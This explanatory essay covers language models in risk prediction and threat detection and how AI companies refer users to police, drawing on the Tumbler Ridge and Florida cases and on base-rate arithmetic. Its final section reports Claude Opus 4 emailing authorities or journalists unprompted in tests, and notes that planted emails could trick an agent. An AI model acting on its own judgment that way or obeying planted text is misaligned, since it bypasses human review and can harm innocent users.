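An analyst can also use a language model to help build a risk formula, for example by giving it a table of old cases and asking it to write the code. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether models would detect that past decisions had affected the outcomes in the table. This matters whenever a decision depends on counterfactual risk, which here means the risk if nobody intervenes.

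Suppose a child-protection hotline has received calls about 200 children with the same recorded facts. Staff investigated 100 of the cases, and 10% of those children were reported again within six months. Of the 100 children whose cases weren't investigated, 40% were reported again. A formula fitted to all 200 will give a risk of 25%, but a worker deciding whether to leave a similar family alone needs the 40% figure. In symbols, the formula estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome for people with facts *X*, but the worker needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the average outcome for those people if nobody intervenes.

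One solution is to fit the formula only to cases in which nobody intervened. As in the Utah study, this works only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. If staff investigated some families because a caller sounded frightened, and nobody recorded that, the 40% would probably be too low for those families.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for child welfare, healthcare and job training, repeating each request 30 times. They counted a response as correct if its code used an accepted method for estimating what would happen without intervention. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11, scored all the responses, including its own. In the cases the researchers checked, its scores for the code agreed closely with an author's.

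| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No explanation | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Explains how the intervention affects outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Explains how the intervention affects outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| States the target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
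| States the target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had the knowledge they needed, because they used it when given a plain description of the setting. Without that description, they usually predicted the recorded outcome. With no explanation, the newer models gave 34 correct child-welfare responses, 24 of them from Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because researchers have analysed that dataset many times, and the models may have learned from those analyses.

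In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without an explanation, the text mentioned the problem but the code didn't solve it. Most of these responses warned that the code estimated something else, which would help an analyst who read carefully. But analysts may not be sceptical enough. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which experts followed their AI agents' preferences 86% of the time, even though researchers had assigned those preferences at random.

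The study tested models on programming tasks, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would make the same mistake when a parole board asks about a prisoner. Even so, the board would be wise to ask a chatbot or a psychologist "How likely is he to attack someone if we release him without supervision?" rather than "How dangerous is he?", because the first question specifies what the board wants to know.

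The mismatch between text and code is also a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer. *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (Abreu Filho, 2026) proposes linking each claim in an assessment to evidence in the file, so that a reader can find and count the unsupported ones. This would expose an invented conviction, but it wouldn't show whether the model had weighed the real ones correctly.

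### Jokes, fiction and real threats

The prisoner said he would "sort out" his former girlfriend's new partner, which could be a plan, a boast or a joke. Language models ought to be better than older software at telling these apart, because they can use the context as well as the words.

*Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online* (Kwon and Kim, 2024) tested models on the titles of posts from a Korean online community. GPT-4 correctly classified all 20 threats and 97.9% of the 500 harmless titles. With only 20 threats, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch is 84% to 100% by Wilson's formula. The 2.1% of harmless titles it wrongly flagged would matter more in practice. If one post in 10,000 were a threat, a website would get about 210 false alarms for each real threat.

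The study also didn't test whether the people who wrote the threats meant them. Researchers usually label messages by what the words express. For example, *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a dataset in which people labelled violent posts and also marked satire and humour. They counted "Hang the traitors" as political violence, but that label doesn't show whether the writer would ever hurt anyone. A model can learn to apply such labels perfectly without learning anything about which writers would hurt someone.

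Real conversations with chatbots may be harder to classify than post titles. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives instructions for labelling chatbot replies that encouraged or helped users to commit violence. The instructions exclude fiction, roleplay and metaphor, but these can be hard to recognise. One example of a reply that should be labelled is "You should want blood", which a reader could take as literal encouragement or as melodrama.

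A chatbot's willingness to help someone is also a poor measure of how well it judges danger. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in late 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks such as school shootings, and eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to assist. Because the researchers were always posing as dangerous people, a chatbot that refused to discuss violence with anyone would have passed, even if it couldn't distinguish a would-be attacker from someone writing a novel.

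To test whether a model can tell sincere threats from venting, researchers would need messages from many people and a record of what each person did later. They would also have to compare the model with a simple rule, such as flagging anyone who names a victim and mentions a weapon. Selective labels would be a problem here too, because the police would intervene in some of the most worrying cases and researchers couldn't observe what those people would have done otherwise. The model would also have to judge more than sincerity, since someone who means a threat may later give up the idea, and someone who was only venting may get drunk a month later and attack the person he wrote about.

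## How AI companies decide to report users to the police

AI companies already have to judge whether threats are sincere. A user who types that he wants to kill his brother may be writing a novel, calming down after a quarrel or planning a murder. The company has to decide whether to ignore him, close his account or call the police.

### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps at the company that runs ChatGPT.

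| Step | Who or what judges | Information used | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), language models, blocklists | Users' messages and behaviour | Human review or nothing |
| Human review | Staff trained on the company's policies | The flagged messages, the surrounding conversation, behaviour over time | Dismissal, a ban, or further investigation |
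| Investigation | Staff using "structured criteria", with outside experts on difficult cases | The same material with more context | An overall level of risk |
| Referral | The company | The investigation's findings | A report to the police if the risk is "imminent and credible" |

If the automated systems miss someone, no human reviews the conversation, so the later steps can't correct the mistake. The investigation resembles structured professional judgment, since staff follow set criteria but can apply them flexibly. OpenAI's statement doesn't list the criteria or identify who makes the final decision.

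Unlike the psychologist who interviewed the prisoner, a reviewer can't watch the user's face, phone a relative or look up a criminal record. But the reviewer may have months of candid messages from a user who thought nobody was reading, whereas the prisoner had good reason to please his interviewer.

The police get involved only if the user seems dangerous to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

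### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before shooting herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An OpenAI vice president wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account, and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

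OpenAI admits all of this, but who made the decision is disputed. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's account based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that safety staff recommended a referral and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, better criteria for reviewers would not have been enough, because the staff who read the chats had already reached the right conclusion.

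The decision may have been correct by the company's own standard. The attack was eight months away, and American prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar discussed her preparations with a man in Washington state from November 2025, five months after the ban. A person can be quite likely to attack someone within a year without planning to do it this week. A rule that requires an imminent threat therefore excludes many of the warnings that would give the police the most time to act.

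The shooting also doesn't show how strong a warning her chats were, because that depends partly on how many harmless users wrote similar things. OpenAI could get a rough idea by counting the similar accounts it has banned.

The police had information that OpenAI lacked. They had gone to the shooter's home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. Together with her chats, this history would have been more alarming than either alone, which is a good reason to tell the police about doubtful cases. According to a relative, the police returned the guns only about a month before the shooting, so a report in June 2025 might have changed that decision. But the police already knew her history, so a report might not have prevented the attack.

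The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found a second account only after her name became public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites these figures to defend the chatbot, but they could also be evidence about the user. If very few harmless people receive that many refusals, the number alone is a strong warning sign.

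The chat logs might settle some of these questions. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that the provincial attorney general complained that the company would not hand them over. A federal judge has since refused to keep the logs sealed, apart from narrow redactions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already begun loosening its referral rules before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Reviewers can now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary said that under these rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI might therefore have caught the case if it had rechecked old bans each time it changed the rules.

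After the shooting, the company promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically check how sensitive its automated systems are. Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. DW reports that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

In October 2026, OpenAI announced milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with accounts linked to a teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so such an alert might have reached her mother if the two had linked their accounts.

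Measures such as ending a chat do much less harm to a user who isn't dangerous than a police visit does, so a company can reasonably use them at a lower level of risk. But ending a chat may also do less to stop an attack, and if the user moves to another chatbot, the company can't see what he writes there.

### The Florida diary

A case from September 2026 raises the opposite worry. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes the arrest report on a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. On 26 September, she allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she allegedly mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance".

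*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated systems flagged a user's messages, and human reviewers read them and told the police. Deputies detained the user at her home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude like a "diary".

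The arrest and the charge are established, but the account of the messages and the sequence of events comes from the arrest report. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the case. Its published policy allows it to share a user's data with the authorities without a legal order if it believes that someone is in imminent danger of death or physical harm and that doing so may help.

It is not known whether she meant to attack anyone. A diary can contain a real plan, but people also write in diaries about things they would never do. A new gun and a named target are more specific than most angry messages, so the referral looks reasonable if the report is accurate. A conviction wouldn't prove that the reviewers had predicted correctly, because she is accused of making the threat, and a court could convict her of that even if she would never have carried it out.

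### How many flags would be false

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in a million is planning an attack in a given three-month period. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers read every flagged conversation. Under a strict threshold, they report 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users. Under a looser one, they report 90% and 5%.

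| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 450 | about 500,000 |
| Reported, strict threshold | 360 | about 5,000 |
| Reported, looser threshold | 405 | about 25,000 |

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack. If each review takes five minutes, the company needs about 87 full-time reviewers to read the flags. The reviewers are excellent by the standards of this field, but attackers are so rare that 93% of the people reported under the strict threshold are harmless.

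With the looser threshold, the company reports 45 more planners and about 20,000 more harmless people, or roughly 440 harmless people for each extra planner. It still fails to report 95 of the 500 planners, 50 of them because the classifier never flagged them for review. To catch these 50, the company would have to improve the classifier or make it more sensitive.

### Two hundred referrals and no results

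OpenAI published its first figure for these reports on 30 October 2026, in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The company said it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the number of referrals shows little. OpenAI's post gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no list of countries, and no count of arrests or charges. It also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, OpenAI reported about one in 2.5 million to the police. That could mean that its reviewers are careful, that its systems miss most dangerous users, or that very few users are dangerous.

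The post linked to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had spent almost two months telling ChatGPT about his wish to kill. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, says the police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June, and arrested him on 19 June. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose. A police official said everything the platform had reported was confirmed.

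The confirmation is weaker than it sounds. The noose suggests that the man was in danger of suicide, but it doesn't show that he would have killed his son, and the laboratory had not yet identified what was in the bottles. He denies meaning to harm the boy. The police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. By September, nobody had charged him. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because an alarming message may have been an answer to a question from ChatGPT.

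The referral may have saved a child's life, but selective labels make this impossible to check, since no one can observe what would have happened without the referral. The case isn't one of the 200, because the arrest came before the third quarter began.

OpenAI can measure its performance much better for images of child sexual abuse than for predictions of violence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when the company fal tested OpenAI's new image classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Reviewers can check such a flag by looking at the image, but they can't check a prediction of violence by rereading the chat. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, but gives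 no figure for referrals over violence.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, it has not specified which figures the report will contain. The number of arrests would be a poor measure of accuracy, since the police may arrest someone for the messages alone. A more useful figure would be how often the police found a weapon or evidence of preparation that the company had not known about. Even that would leave out the people whom OpenAI reviewed but did not report. To estimate how many attackers it misses, someone would have to check whether those people later appeared in police records, which would require the police to share data about people, most of whom are harmless.

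### Where to set the threshold

Victims' families and the province of British Columbia want AI companies to report more users to the police. By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province is also asking for a court order that would change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

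The case for a lower threshold is that a missed massacre is far worse than an unnecessary phone call to the police. In the illustration, the lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a planner is more than about 440 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, assuming that a report always prevents the attack. If a report prevents the attack only one time in ten, the ratio rises to about 4,400. Many people would accept even that ratio for a school shooting if the harmless people received only a polite visit, but far fewer would if reports often led to 54 days in a cell.

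How readily a company should report users therefore depends largely on what the police do. A company could justify a much lower threshold for reporting if it could refer people to a threat assessment team, which has gentler options than arrest, than if its report could only send an armed officer to their door. But the company can't choose the response, and a tip sent abroad may reach a police force it knows nothing about.

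More reports could also make the police less effective. If the company reported 25,000 harmless people instead of 5,000, officers would have less time for each report and might start to dismiss them all.

The other main objection is about privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long opposed laws that push companies to scan private messages on behalf of the state. People with violent thoughts may also stop writing about them if they expect a report. The Brazilian farmer wrote in one message that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill came from, a question a therapist would welcome. If such users stop writing about these thoughts, the company loses evidence and a chance to steer them towards help. Nobody knows how often this happens, but each widely reported arrest probably makes it more common.

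### Is there a legal duty to report?

Therapists in California have had a duty of this kind since 1976, when the state's Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

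In December 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it has no "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's. The company has a reasonable point, since a therapist meets a few dozen patients in person and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it never meets. The argument is weaker once staff have singled out one user and read her chats, because the company then knows something specific about a particular person, as a therapist does, though it may still not know whom she would attack.

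OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). This free speech argument is more relevant to whether the company is liable for what ChatGPT wrote than to whether it should have called the police.

Existing laws mostly deal with what a company must do once it knows about a danger. American federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but doesn't require them to look for it. It permits them to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Legislators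 wrote that rule for services that store users' content, and it is less clear how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

A duty that begins only when a company becomes aware of a threat gives it a reason to look less carefully. A duty to search would avoid this. But in the United States, if the government forced a company to search private chats, a court might treat the search as the government's own and exclude the evidence because nobody had a warrant.

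### Models that contact the police themselves

OpenAI says that software flags a conversation and people assess it before the company refers anyone to the police. A language model with access to email could report a user without that human review. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or journalists. The researchers had given it access to email, told it to act boldly, and shown it invented evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users.

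Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules discourage AI models from reporting users themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. It says that the model's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has no system for handling such reports. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that a model should not make itself an enforcer of laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Neither rule prevents company staff from reporting a user whom the company's software has flagged.

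The question is becoming more practical as companies release agents that act without waiting for instructions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects, with a separate check before they act. An agent that reads someone's email and calendar would have more context than a reviewer who sees only chats. It would also be easier to deceive, since anyone who could email the user could plant a fake murder plot. In the illustration, a model that reported every user the classifier flagged would send the police about 500,000 false alarms every three months.
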